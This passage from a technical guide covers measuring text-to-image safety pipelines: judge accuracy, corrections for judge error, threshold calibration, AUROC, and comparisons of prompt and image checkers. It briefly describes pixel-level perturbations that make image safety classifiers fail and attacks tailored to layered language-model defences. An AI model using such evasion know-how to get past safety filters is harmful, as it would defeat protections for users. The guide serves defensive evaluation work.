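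ImageGuard receives a picture and written definitions of the categories, and answers with a verdict and a category. Li and colleagues added attention layers that connect the instruction to regions of the picture, and a training objective that matches pictures with captions. They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and detection rate *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

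Ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled images raised the overall F1 from 0.55 to 0.84, and the two additions together brought it to 0.86. Most of the improvement therefore came from the labelled data.

ImageGuard scored 0.78 for toxicity (which includes sexual, hateful and violent content) and 0.88 for privacy on images from prompts outside the training set and some further real pictures. GPT-4o scored 0.47 and 0.36. ImageGuard had an advantage because the test required the right category as well as the right verdict, and it had been trained on those categories. The gap was smaller on three test sets from other researchers, where ImageGuard scored 0.68 to 0.70 and GPT-4o 0.52 to 0.63. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer general models may do better.

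Li and colleagues also measured how well ImageGuard agreed with people on pictures from HunyuanDiT, a generator that had supplied none of its training images. Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two raters, was 0.66 for toxicity and 0.61 for privacy, compared with only 0.17 and 0.08 for a CLIP-based judge. ImageGuard rated about half of HunyuanDiT's toxicity pictures safe. If people did too, a kappa of 0.66 means that they and ImageGuard agreed on about 83% of them. That is far better than chance, but they still disagreed on about one picture in six, so a difference of a few points between two pipelines could come entirely from the judge.

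ImageGuard's reliability also varies by category. Its F1 was 0.93 for sexual content, 0.62 for hate and 0.47 for humiliation. T2ISafety reports a safety rate for hate of 54% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in one comparison and 97% in another. The two comparisons may differ in whether they count an image from a hate prompt as unsafe when the judge assigns it to another category. Testers need to settle that rule before they compare pipelines.

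### Whether the judge should receive the prompt

The judge can usually recognise nudity and gore from the image alone, but may need the prompt to recognise privacy violations and discrimination. The judge can't tell a portrait of a private individual from any other portrait unless the prompt names her. A picture of a woman mopping a floor is ordinary, but it is a demeaning stereotype if the prompt asked for "what women are good for".

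A judge that sees the prompt may rate the request instead of the image. If a prompt for mutilated soldiers produces an empty field, the judge may still label the picture unsafe. A prompt checker would probably have blocked that request, so this error makes pipelines without a prompt checker look worse than they are. Conversely, a prompt that describes blood as red paint could lead the judge to label a gory picture safe.

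It is sensible to judge nudity and gore from the image alone, and privacy and discrimination from the image and the user's original prompt. Testers must apply the same rules to every pipeline. Where it is unclear whether a category requires the prompt, they can run the judge with and without it and have people review the images whose verdicts change. Reason-driven detection is a middle option in which the judge receives a description of the harm expected from the prompt, but not the prompt itself.

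### Correcting for judge error

Suppose a pipeline shows 1,000 images, of which 20 (2%) are unsafe. A judge that detects 90% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable ones would flag 18 of the 20 unsafe images and about 29 of the 980 acceptable ones. The measured unsafe rate would be 4.7%, and more than half of the flags would be wrong, even though the judge's error rates seem low.

If π is the true unsafe rate, *d* the judge's detection rate and *f* its false alarm rate, the reported rate is

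*r* = π*d* + (1 − π)*f*.

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Here the corrected rate is (4.74% − 3%) / (90% − 3%), or 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on estimating prevalence from imperfect tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

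The uncorrected rate also understates improvements. If a better pipeline halves the true rate to 1%, the rate measured with the same judge falls from 4.7% to 3.9%, a reduction of less than a fifth. The uncorrected rates still rank the two pipelines correctly, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both.

#### How many human labels the correction needs

The tester has to estimate *d* and *f* from images that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues show how to divide the labels between unsafe and acceptable images. Under their rule, the tester in the example above would use about eleven acceptable images for every unsafe one, because a small error in *f* applies to nearly all the images shown.

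With 550 acceptable and 50 unsafe labelled images, and judge verdicts on 10,000 more, their variance formula gives a margin of about 1.7 percentage points around the 2% estimate. Having people label 600 randomly chosen displayed images and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about 1.1 points, so human labels alone give the better estimate here. Lee and colleagues found the same for text answers on the Chatbot Arena benchmark, where none of the seven judges tested did better than using the human labels directly. The correction is most useful when the judge is very accurate and unsafe images are common, as they may be in a test of plainly harmful prompts.

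#### When the errors differ between pipelines

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled images and the images under test. The two sets may contain different proportions of unsafe images, but the unsafe images must be equally hard to recognise in both. Unsafe images that a checker has missed are probably harder to recognise than average, so a detection rate measured on unfiltered images will tend to be too high for them.

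Comparisons can fail even more badly. In this invented example, pipeline B uses model-side safety that dresses people in skin-coloured clothing, which the judge often mistakes for nudity:

| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Judge's detection rate | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's false alarm rate | 3% | 5% |
| Reported rate | 4.7% | 5.9% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 2.0% | 3.3% |
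| Corrected with each pipeline's own error rates | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Applying A's error rates to both pipelines makes the safer one appear worse. A two-point difference in the false alarm rate was enough to reverse the ranking.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data, with exam answers instead of images. On biology questions, the language model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a third model, acting as judge, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with the same estimates of the judge's error rates increased the false deficit to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

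Fiedler recommends reporting *d* − *f* for each system, and the difference between the two systems' values, as a warning sign, but this check can miss errors. In his mathematics test the difference was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction produced a false gap of 8.9 points between two nearly equal models. In the pipeline example the two values are 0.87 and 0.85, which few testers would find alarming. When unsafe images are rare, testers also need to compare the false alarm rates separately.

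It is safer to have people label images from every pipeline. PPI++, the method that did best in Fiedler's tests, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose people find that 2.5% of the images in a random sample from pipeline A are unsafe. The judge flags 5.5% of that sample but only 4.7% of all the pipeline's images, so the sample probably contains slightly too many unsafe ones. PPI++ corrects the human figure by a fraction of the difference between the judge's two rates. With the error rates above, the best fraction is about 0.38, and the estimate is 2.5% + 0.38 × (4.7% − 5.5%), or 2.2%. The method can still be wrong. In the biology test, it put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

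### Checking the judge against people

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Turn the policy's category definitions into a rubric, and add a rule for pictures that are too unclear to judge.
2. Draw a random sample of the images that each pipeline displayed, including images that the judge called safe.
3. Mix the samples and have two people label every image independently, without knowing which pipeline made it or what the judge decided. A third person settles disagreements.
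4. Report how often the annotators agreed with each other, and the judge's detection and false alarm rates for each pipeline.
5. Score all the images again with a second judge that has a different base model and different training data.

Checking only flagged images reveals the judge's false alarms but not its misses. Cheng and colleagues also checked what their judge had passed, though for prompts rather than images. They had used Gemini 2.0 Flash both to write harmless prompts and to filter out harmful ones, and worried that it would pass too many of its own prompts. People then labelled 100 prompts in each category. In every category, more than 92% of the prompts that Gemini had classed as harmless were harmless. An error rate of several percent is tolerable when building a prompt set, but the same rate among displayed images would mean more undetected unsafe images than the 2% in the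 example.

Finding no misses in a small sample is weak evidence that the judge rarely misses unsafe images. If people examine 300 images that the judge called safe and find none unsafe, about 1% of all the images it calls safe could still be unsafe.

When unsafe images are rare, annotators can agree on nearly all images and still often disagree about which ones are unsafe. Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 1,000 images unsafe but have only 10 of them in common. They agree on 98% of the images, but kappa is only 0.49. The tester should therefore publish both figures and the underlying counts.

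A second judge shows whether the ranking depends on the first. T2I-RiskyPrompt reports two sets of results for pornographic, violent, disturbing and illegal content. With LAION's detector and Q16 as judges, Stable Diffusion XL looked safer than Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 61% risky images against 69%. With reason-driven detection, the averages over the same four categories were 79% for XL and 77% for 1.4. The judge may not be the only cause of the reversal, because the second method counted a prompt as risky if either of two images was. If the ranking reverses between judges that use the same images and counting rule, the tester should treat the pipelines as tied unless the human labels show a difference.

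## Comparing single checkers at the same false block rate

Most checkers come with a threshold that their developer chose, and some developers are far more cautious about false blocks than others. Comparing checkers at their default settings therefore measures that caution as well as each checker's ability to tell safe from unsafe. The best-known published tables for image services have this problem.

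### Prompt checkers at their default settings

Jin and colleagues ran twelve prompt-checker configurations on 15,750 prompts, of which 10,000 were benign, 3,750 plainly harmful and 2,000 adversarial. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, general chat models from 2024, both with and without worked examples in the instruction. Accuracy is the share of all prompts that the checker classified correctly. The text below the table explains AUROC.

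| Prompt checker | Detection rate | False block rate | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15.6% | 1.55% | 68.2% | 0.26 | 0.570 |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 83.5% | 14.62% | 84.7% | 0.80 | 0.923 |
| DistilBERT classifier | 63.5% | 2.22% | 85.3% | 0.76 | 0.882 |
| DistilRoBERTa classifier | 40.7% | 1.05% | 77.7% | 0.57 | 0.844 |
| Azure text moderation | 32.4% | 0.24% | 76.3% | 0.49 | 0.776 |
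| Google text moderation | 75.9% | 9.63% | 82.6% | 0.79 | 0.907 |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 43.8% | 0.14% | 79.4% | 0.61 | 0.933 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 0.00% | 68.1% | 0.00 | 0.661 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.76% | 85.4% | 0.81 | 0.851 |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 6.68% | 87.2% | 0.81 | 0.849 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.81% | 61.8% | 0.63 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.7% | 28.69% | 76.9% | 0.73 | 0.790 |

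GPT-4o-mini beats OpenAI's moderation service on accuracy and F1, but it wrongly blocked 1,376 of the benign prompts, while the moderation service wrongly blocked 14. Neither score shows how many harmful prompts the moderation service would catch if it were also allowed 1,376 false blocks.

The worked examples had much the same effect as changing the threshold. They halved GPT-4o-mini's false blocks and lowered its detection by 7 points, but barely changed its F1.

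Some pairs are easy to rank because one checker has a higher detection rate and a lower false block rate. OpenAI's service beats Azure's, the DistilRoBERTa classifier and the word list on both measures, and GPT-4o-mini with examples does the same against Google's service. The Llama Guard 3 row is best ignored because its published accuracy of 68.1% doesn't fit the two zeros beside it. A checker that blocked nothing would score 63.5% on these prompts.

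GPT-4o's false block rate of 55% may be partly due to its instructions. Jin and colleagues told the GPT checkers to class any prompt that mentioned a famous person or requested copyrighted artwork as unsafe. One of the examples of copyright infringement in the instructions is an anime portrait whose prompt names an artist and several studios. People often name artists in Stable Diffusion prompts to get a particular style, so GPT-4o may have applied the rule more literally than the people who labelled the prompts. A tester should read a sample of each checker's false blocks before counting them all as errors.

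### What AUROC measures

Setting a checker's threshold to block more raises both its detection rate and its false block rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false block rate across all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under this curve. A perfect checker scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting as half. A tester can therefore compute it from the ranking of the scores alone, using the Mann–Whitney statistic, as *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* explains for medical tests.

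A checker can miss many unsafe prompts because its scores rank prompts poorly or because its default threshold is too high, and AUROC helps distinguish the two. At its default threshold, OpenAI's text service missed more than half of the unsafe prompts, but its AUROC of 0.933 is the highest in the table. Its scores rank prompts well, so a lower threshold would catch many more of the unsafe ones.

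The figure means something else for a checker that answers only yes or no. Such a checker has a single point on the plot, with detection rate *d* and false block rate *f*. Software that computes AUROC joins this point to the two corners with straight lines, and the area underneath is

AUROC = (*d* + 1 − *f*) / 2.

This is the average of the detection rate and the share of acceptable items that the checker passes. For GPT-4o-mini it is (0.8395 + 0.8624) / 2 = 0.851, which matches the published value. The formula also reproduces the published AUROC of the other three GPT configurations and the word list. Jin and colleagues told the GPT checkers to reply with only "SAFE" or "UNSAFE", so there were no scores to rank.

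The same formula gives OpenAI's service 0.718 at its default threshold, instead of 0.933. The drop comes entirely from discarding the service's scores, since its decisions stay the same. So the 0.933 and GPT-4o-mini's 0.851 measure different things, and the gap between them is not evidence that OpenAI's service is better.

AUROC covers every false block rate from 0 to 100%, including rates no service would accept, such as blocking half of all acceptable requests. It therefore isn't enough to decide which of two checkers an operator should use, even when both return scores. Based on the published figures for OpenAI's service, the service's detection rate at GPT-4o-mini's false block rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate of 84% falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the table which of the two is better at that false block rate.

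### Setting each threshold on separate benign examples

To compare the checkers fairly, the tester gives them all the same allowance of false blocks:

1. Choose a false block rate that the service can tolerate, and state it before testing.
2. Collect benign prompts or images that resemble the service's ordinary traffic, and keep them out of the final test.
3. Run each checker on them and set its threshold so that it blocks no more than the chosen share.
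4. Freeze the thresholds. Then measure detection on the unsafe test items and the false block rate on a fresh set of benign ones.

The thresholds will look unrelated. In *Not Safe for All* (2026), a test of how filters treat different English dialects, the default is 0.5 for one text classifier and 9.0131 for Latent Guard. OpenAI's service returns a separate score for each category of harm, so the tester has to calibrate the final decision to block. Five categories that each wrongly block 1% of prompts could together wrongly block up to 5%.

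Li and colleagues provide a worked example in their October 2026 paper on stopping unsafe generations early. For a new request with risk score *s*, they count how many of *n* benign calibration prompts scored at least as high, and compute

*p*(*s*) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ *s*) / (*n* + 1).

The detector blocks the request if *p*(*s*) is at most the chosen limit α. With the 200 calibration prompts and α = 0.075, this gives the cut-off of 14 prompts mentioned earlier. If new benign prompts resemble the calibration prompts, this rule keeps the average false block rate at or below 7.5%.

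In their tests the false block rate averaged 4.2%, which was under the limit. But when they applied the same rule to simpler versions of the detector, each of which read the generator's activations at only one step, the rates averaged 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4%. Rates so far above 7.5% suggest that the calibration and evaluation prompts differed in some way that affected the scores. This is why step 4 is to measure the false block rate again rather than assume it matches the target.

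A threshold set on few calibration prompts is also less reliable. With 200 prompts and a 7.5% limit, the threshold depends on the 15 or so highest scores, and the actual false block rate can easily be a quarter higher or lower than intended. With a 0.5% limit, it would take about 3,000 prompts to make the threshold equally stable.

#### Detection at a matched 5%

For their main comparison, Li and colleagues set every detector to a false block rate of 5%. These are the average detection rates with Stable Diffusion 1.4, over six collections of nudity prompts and two of violence prompts:

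| Detector | What it reads | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW Text Classifier | prompt | 22% | 28% |
| Latent Guard | prompt | 43% | 37% |
| GuardT2I | prompt | 59% | 21% |
| DAG | generation in progress | 68% | 31% |
| Wukong | generation in progress | 83% | 85% |
| IGD | generation in progress | 94% | 87% |
| Li and colleagues' detector | generation in progress | 98% | 92% |

The first row shows how much the threshold matters. In Jin and colleagues' test, a text classifier detected 94% to 98% of the MMA-Diffusion attack prompts at a false block rate of 14.6%. What appears to be the same classifier detected 46% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts that Li and colleagues used, at a false block rate of 5%. The two teams may have chosen different prompts from that attack, but the stricter threshold probably explains much of the drop.

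Li and colleagues set the table's 5% thresholds on the same 300 benign prompts they used to measure false blocks, rather than on the separate calibration set. They did this for every detector, so the ranking should hold, but an operator can't set a threshold using future traffic. The top-ranked detector is also their own, and they fitted a separate copy for each generator and each type of harm. An operator who ran the nudity and violence copies together, each at a 5% false block rate, could block nearly 10% of acceptable requests, whereas a general text classifier covers several harms at a single 5% rate.

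#### Checkers without an adjustable threshold

If a checker gives only yes or no answers, the tester can match the others to its false block rate. The tester measures that rate on the calibration set, moves every adjustable checker to it, and then compares the share of unsafe prompts each one catches. In Jin and colleagues' test, this would mean lowering the threshold of OpenAI's service until it blocked 13.8% of benign prompts and checking whether it then caught more than 84% of the unsafe ones.

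If the fixed checker blocks too much for the service, it is unusable even if it wins such a comparison. The tester can try to get a score out of it by asking a chat model for a risk rating from 0 to 100, or by running several differently worded instructions and counting the "unsafe" answers. Either change creates a new checker, so the tester has to measure its error rates and running cost from scratch.

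When neither approach is possible, the tester should report the fixed checker's two rates as a single point and rank that checker only against others that are better on both rates or worse on both.

### How many blocks are correct

The right false block rate depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. About 37% of the prompts in Jin and colleagues' test were harmful or adversarial. In a real service the share may be far lower. Suppose that it is 1%, and that both checkers keep the error rates from the table. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are then harmful and 9,900 acceptable:

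| | GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI Omni-Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 84 | 44 |
| Harmful requests missed | 16 | 56 |
| Acceptable requests blocked | 1,362 | 14 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 6% | 76% |

The last row is the precision. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, then

precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

GPT-4o-mini catches 40 more harmful requests but wrongly refuses 1,348 more acceptable ones, or about 34 for each extra catch. Some operators might accept that ratio for the most serious categories, but few would for ordinary violence. The 76% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 14 false blocks in the original test.

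The change in the mix also reverses the earlier ranking, even though the checkers are the same. At 1% harmful, OpenAI's service has an accuracy of 99.3% and an F1 of 0.56, while GPT-4o-mini has 86.2% and 0.11. AUROC would stay the same because it doesn't depend on the proportion of positive cases, as *Effect of non-linearity of a predictor* points out in a medical setting.

The same formula helps in choosing the target rate. Li and colleagues used a false block rate of 5%. If 1% of requests are harmful, a checker with that rate would be right in only 17% of its blocks, even if it caught every harmful request. For half of its blocks to be correct, a checker that detects 84% of harmful requests would need a false block rate of about 0.85%. A comparison at 5% may therefore not show which checker is best at the rate an operator would use.

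### Image checkers

Jin and colleagues tested image checkers on 6,000 benign and 5,439 unsafe pictures from ten generators. One checker was LlavaGuard 1.2, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, tuned for moderation.

| Image checker | Detection rate | False block rate | F1 | AUROC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.35% | 0.55 | 0.769 | 0.14 s |
| MultiHeaded | 53.5% | 4.18% | 0.68 | 0.870 | 0.20 s |
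| MultiHeaded, fine-tuned | 54.7% | 5.75% | 0.68 | 0.877 | 0.21 s |
| Azure image moderation | 21.4% | 0.12% | 0.35 | 0.699 | not given |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 4.0% | 0.30% | 0.08 | 0.504 | not given |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.06% | 0.60 | 0.704 | 12.6 s |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.90% | 0.91 | 0.918 | not given |

GPT-4o has a higher detection rate and a lower false block rate than Q16, LlavaGuard and both versions of MultiHeaded, so that result doesn't depend on the thresholds. But GPT-4o had an advantage, because its instruction listed the test's categories, some of which the older checkers don't cover. LlavaGuard also does better than Q16 on both rates, yet its AUROC is lower, at 0.704. LlavaGuard gave only yes or no answers, and the AUROC formula for such checkers gives the same value.

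OpenAI's service had an AUROC of 0.504 on images, which is hardly better than guessing, so no threshold would have made it useful. This is odd for a commercial product and may point to a fault in how the test handled the service's scores. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports a very different result for a checker it calls the Moderation API, which is probably the same service. On 400 generated images, that checker agreed with human labels 89% of the time, compared with 74% for a classifier from the earlier Unsafe Diffusion project and 59% for the Stable Diffusion safety checker. Agreement here means accuracy, so these figures also depend on the thresholds and the share of unsafe images. Still, the two results differ enough that operators should test the service on their own images before accepting either.

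Newer checkers differ just as widely at their default settings. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of unsafe images in training data, ran four checkers on the same 7.94 million images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of them, ShieldGemma 1.7%, the Stable Diffusion safety checker 2.4% and Llama Guard 3 12.8%. People didn't label those images, so the figures don't show which checker was right. Llama Guard 3 flagged about one in eight of the images that LlavaGuard passed, so comparing the two checkers' detection rates at those settings would mean very little.

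Some checkers accept more than one kind of input. *FVH-Bench* (2026), which tests image generators and detectors, runs Llama Guard 4 on the picture alone and on the picture with its prompt, and measures detection and false positives for each detector. Adding the prompt can shift the scores, so each setup needs its own threshold.

#### Results by category

Qu and colleagues tested eight image classifiers on their UnsafeBench pictures. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results describe the classifiers of that time. These are the F1 scores for five of the eleven categories, with a dash where the classifier doesn't cover the category:

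| Classifier | Hate | Violence | Sexual | Shocking | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.53 | 0.65 | – | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | – | – | 0.79 | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector | – | – | 0.74 | – | – |
| NudeNet | – | – | 0.62 | – | – |
| LLaVA | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
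| GPT-4V | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

GPT-4V had the best overall score, 0.71, but its score varied with the wording of the instruction. It scored 0.61 when asked only to classify the image, and 0.68 and 0.71 with the two instructions that included the policy's definitions.

Q16 has a higher F1 score than GPT-4V on hate, an apparent exception, but here too the scores depend on the classifiers' thresholds as well as their ability. Q16 detected 69% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the others. GPT-4V detected 86% and wrongly flagged 43%. These rates imply that about 16% of the test images in this category were hateful, and with so few, false flags lower F1 sharply. If half had been hateful, both classifiers would have scored about 0.75.

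#### Real and generated pictures

Several classifiers did worse on generated pictures than on real ones. For sexual images, F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.73 for the Stable Diffusion safety checker, from 0.78 to 0.68 for NSFW_Detector and from 0.65 to 0.60 for NudeNet. For violent images, GPT-4V's F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.71. But F1 on sexual images rose from 0.69 to 0.82 for MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated pictures.

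Qu and colleagues noticed that the classifiers often missed generated pictures that had an artistic style or were arranged in a grid. To test this, they took real unsafe photographs that the classifiers had recognised, applied an oil-painting effect at increasing strengths, and tiled the photographs in grids of up to four by four. After they removed cases where the editing had changed the content, 17 photographs and 153 variations remained. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally missed more of them as the effect grew stronger or the grid larger. The sample is small, but it supports the warning in *InGuard* (2026) that classifiers built for natural images may need adapting before they can check generated ones. A tester should therefore calibrate an image checker on benign pictures from the generator it will guard.

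#### Small changes to the pixels

Qu and colleagues also altered images that the classifiers had judged correctly, changing each pixel by at most 1% of its range. Random noise had almost no effect, but changes computed from the classifier's own weights caused many errors. The strongest method left the five conventional classifiers right on less than 1% of the images, while LLaVA was still right on 71% of the real pictures and 59% of the generated ones. Further training on UnsafeBench raised LLaVA's figure to 93% on held-out UnsafeBench images.

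This attack matters less to a text-to-image service than to a site that accepts uploads, because the service generates the picture and the user controls only the prompt. An attacker would also need the checker's weights, or a similar model to test the attack on.

### A filter test without false blocks

Zhang and colleagues added several filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran their T2I-RiskyPrompt set through each version. The risk ratio is again the share of prompts for which either of the two images was risky and got past the filter.

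| Filter | What it checks | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| Keyword list | prompt | 12% |
| NSFW text classifier | prompt | 17% |
| Q16 | image | 51% |
| LAION's NSFW detector | image | 66% |

Zhang and colleagues built their keyword list from the test prompts themselves, which may explain why it appears to be the best single filter and why they conclude that risks are generally easier to spot in prompts than in images. GPT-4o extracted keywords from each prompt, and the team kept the 20 most frequent for most categories. For logos, cartoon characters and political figures, they included every name that appeared in the prompts. The list matched 93% of the prompts it came from, while the ready-made word list in Jin and colleagues' test caught 16% of the prompts in that test.

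The filter results don't include false block rates, so we don't know how often the long list blocks harmless requests. Risk ratio alone isn't enough to compare filters, because a filter that blocks everything would get the best possible score.

A fair version of this test would build the keyword list from one part of the prompts and test it on another part that covers different subjects. It would also run every filter on benign prompts and adjust the filters to the same false block rate. A keyword list has no score threshold to adjust, but the tester can add words to raise the rate or remove words to lower it, starting with the words that cause the most false blocks per harmful prompt caught.

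### Running time and cost

Results should include running time alongside the two error rates, because the checkers differ more in speed than in accuracy. LlavaGuard took 87 times as long per image as Q16 and detected 4 percentage points more of the unsafe images. Fine-tuning MultiHeaded added about 9 milliseconds to its running time.

A checker's delay matters more when the generator is fast. Li and colleagues timed a full run on a single consumer graphics card at 2.7 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 62 seconds for Z-Image, a newer model. LlavaGuard's 12.6 seconds would be nearly five times the Stable Diffusion run but about a fifth of the Z-Image run. These comparisons are rough because the two teams may have used different hardware. A tester should time every checker on the machines the service will use, at a realistic load, and report times for the slowest few percent of requests as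 well as the median. For hosted services, the measured time should include the network delay.

Cost should be treated the same way. Qu and colleagues give a price of about $20 per thousand images for GPT-4V, and more if it is asked several questions about each image. At $20 per thousand, if 1% of the images were unsafe, each unsafe image caught would cost at least $2. Prices have changed since then, so the tester should record the price on the test date, the model version and the number of calls per item. If a chat model needs several calls to produce a usable score, its time and cost should include all of them.

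## Measuring the pipeline as a whole

Two checkers with good separate scores can still make a weak pipeline if they miss the same images. To detect this overlap, a tester needs each checker's results on the same requests. Jin and colleagues tested prompt checkers on one set of prompts and image checkers on a separate set of pictures. They also ran GPT-4o-mini and MultiHeaded together against several attacks, but published only the share of prompts that got past both, so readers can't tell which checker stopped the rest.

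### Running the test with blocking switched off

The solution is to let every request run to the end and record what each layer would have done:

1. Set each checker to the threshold it will have in the service, but have it log its decision instead of acting on it.
2. Run the generator on every request. Save the image, the random seed and any rewritten version of the prompt.
3. Run each checker on the text or image that it would receive in the live service, and save its score as well as its verdict.
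4. Have the judge label the same image without seeing the checkers' verdicts.
5. Put all of this in one row per image.

The tester can then work out the result of any combination of checkers from the rows. A pipeline with both checkers blocks a row if either verdict is "block", and a pipeline with only the image checker ignores the prompt checker's column. Because the rows include scores, the tester can also try other thresholds without generating new images. Four checkers give 16 combinations, including the one with no checkers, and a single run covers them all.

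The run is slow because the generator also has to process the requests that the service would have refused. At one minute per image, 5,000 requests take about three and a half days on one graphics card. The run also creates unsafe images that the live service would never have made, so the tester has to restrict access to them and leave out any category that is illegal to generate.

Operators sometimes add a new checker to a live service in logging mode while the existing layers continue to block. This is an easy way to measure false blocks on real traffic. But the log covers only requests that the existing layers let through, so operators can't use it to tell whether the new checker could replace one of those layers.

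### What is lost when blocking stays on

A blocked prompt leaves no image for the next layer to check or the judge to label. In the first section's invented example of 100 requests, the prompt checker would block 16, so the generator would make only 84 images. The judge would label 8 of those images unsafe, and the image checker would block 3 of those 8.

The tester would no longer know that 12 of the 16 refused prompts would have led to unsafe images. As far as the tester could tell, the number could be anything from 0 to 16, so the pipeline's detection rate could be anywhere from 3 in 8 (38%) to 19 in 24 (79%). The tester also wouldn't know that the image checker would have caught 9 of those 12 images on its own.

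The unsafe-shown rate is the same whether the other layers block or only log, because 5 of the 100 requests end with an unsafe image on the screen either way. People who test a hosted service from outside usually can't switch its blocking off, so they can report the unsafe-shown rate and the share of requests refused, but not a detection rate for the pipeline or for any layer.

### Combining error rates

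Without a joint test, people often estimate a pipeline's performance from the separate scores. An unsafe image reaches the user only if every layer misses it. If layer *i* misses a share *m*ᵢ of unsafe images and the layers' errors are independent, the miss rates multiply:

combined miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₖ.

An acceptable image reaches the user only if every layer passes it. With false block rates *f*ᵢ, and again assuming independence,

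combined false block rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₖ).

The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses both rules in an example program and warns that the first holds only if the layers are independent. By these rules, three layers that each miss 20% of unsafe images and wrongly block 3% of acceptable ones would together miss 0.8% and wrongly block 8.7%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rule for two layers that judge the same inputs. Their paper is about defences for language models, but the formula holds for any two yes-or-no decisions:

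share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and positive if the layers tend to miss the same images. In the 100-request example, 25% of the unsafe images get past both checkers, instead of the 16% expected if the misses were independent, so ρ is about 0.38.

The pipeline's detection rate depends on how much the checkers' misses overlap, as well as on their separate scores. If two checkers each miss 40% of unsafe images, the pipeline's detection rate could be anywhere from 60%, if they miss exactly the same images, to 100%, if they have no misses in common.

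Overlap also affects false blocks, but there it helps. The two checkers in the example wrongly block 5% and 3.75% of acceptable images. If their errors were independent, they would together block 8.6%. The actual rate is 7.5%, because one acceptable image triggers both checkers and counts only once.

#### Why checkers miss the same images

Multiplying two checkers' miss rates underestimates how often both fail if they find the same images hard. Suppose that half of the unsafe images in a test show nudity and half show gore, and that each checker catches 90% of the nudity but only 10% of the gore. Each checker then misses 50% overall, and multiplying these rates gives a combined miss rate of 25%. But even if the checkers' errors are independent within each category, both miss 1% of the nudity and 81% of the gore, which is 41% of the whole set. The tester should therefore measure joint misses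 separately for each category, since the overall correlation may come entirely from one category that neither checker covers.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this effect with seven defences around a language model. They attacked each defence separately on the same 100 harmful requests. In the fifteen pairs that didn't include the strongest defence, the correlation between the requests that got through averaged 0.585. When they accounted for how easily each request succeeded with no defence in place, it fell to 0.171. Most of the apparent overlap therefore came from the requests rather than from similarities between the defences. (Each defence faced prompts tailored to it, so these figures describe which harmful subjects got through, not joint misses on identical prompts.)

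Checkers can also share weaknesses because of how developers built them. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for layered safeguards, lists shared training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure as causes of joint failure. Another cause is language, as in the data governance textbook's example of Telugu written in Latin letters, which neither the input nor the output classifier can parse.

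A shared weakness limits what extra layers can achieve. Suppose every checker misses unsafe images in a certain drawing style, which make up 3% of the total, and each checker independently misses 20% of the rest. Three checkers together miss 3.8% of all unsafe images, four miss 3.2% and ten miss 3.0%. To get below 3%, the operator needs a checker that can recognise unsafe images in that style.

Software engineers encountered the same problem decades ago. Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write programs to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this experiment and a recent one by Nogueira and colleagues, who compared code from twelve AI models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five models improved reliability by less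 than half as much as it would have if the models' errors were independent.

### A worked example from OpenAI

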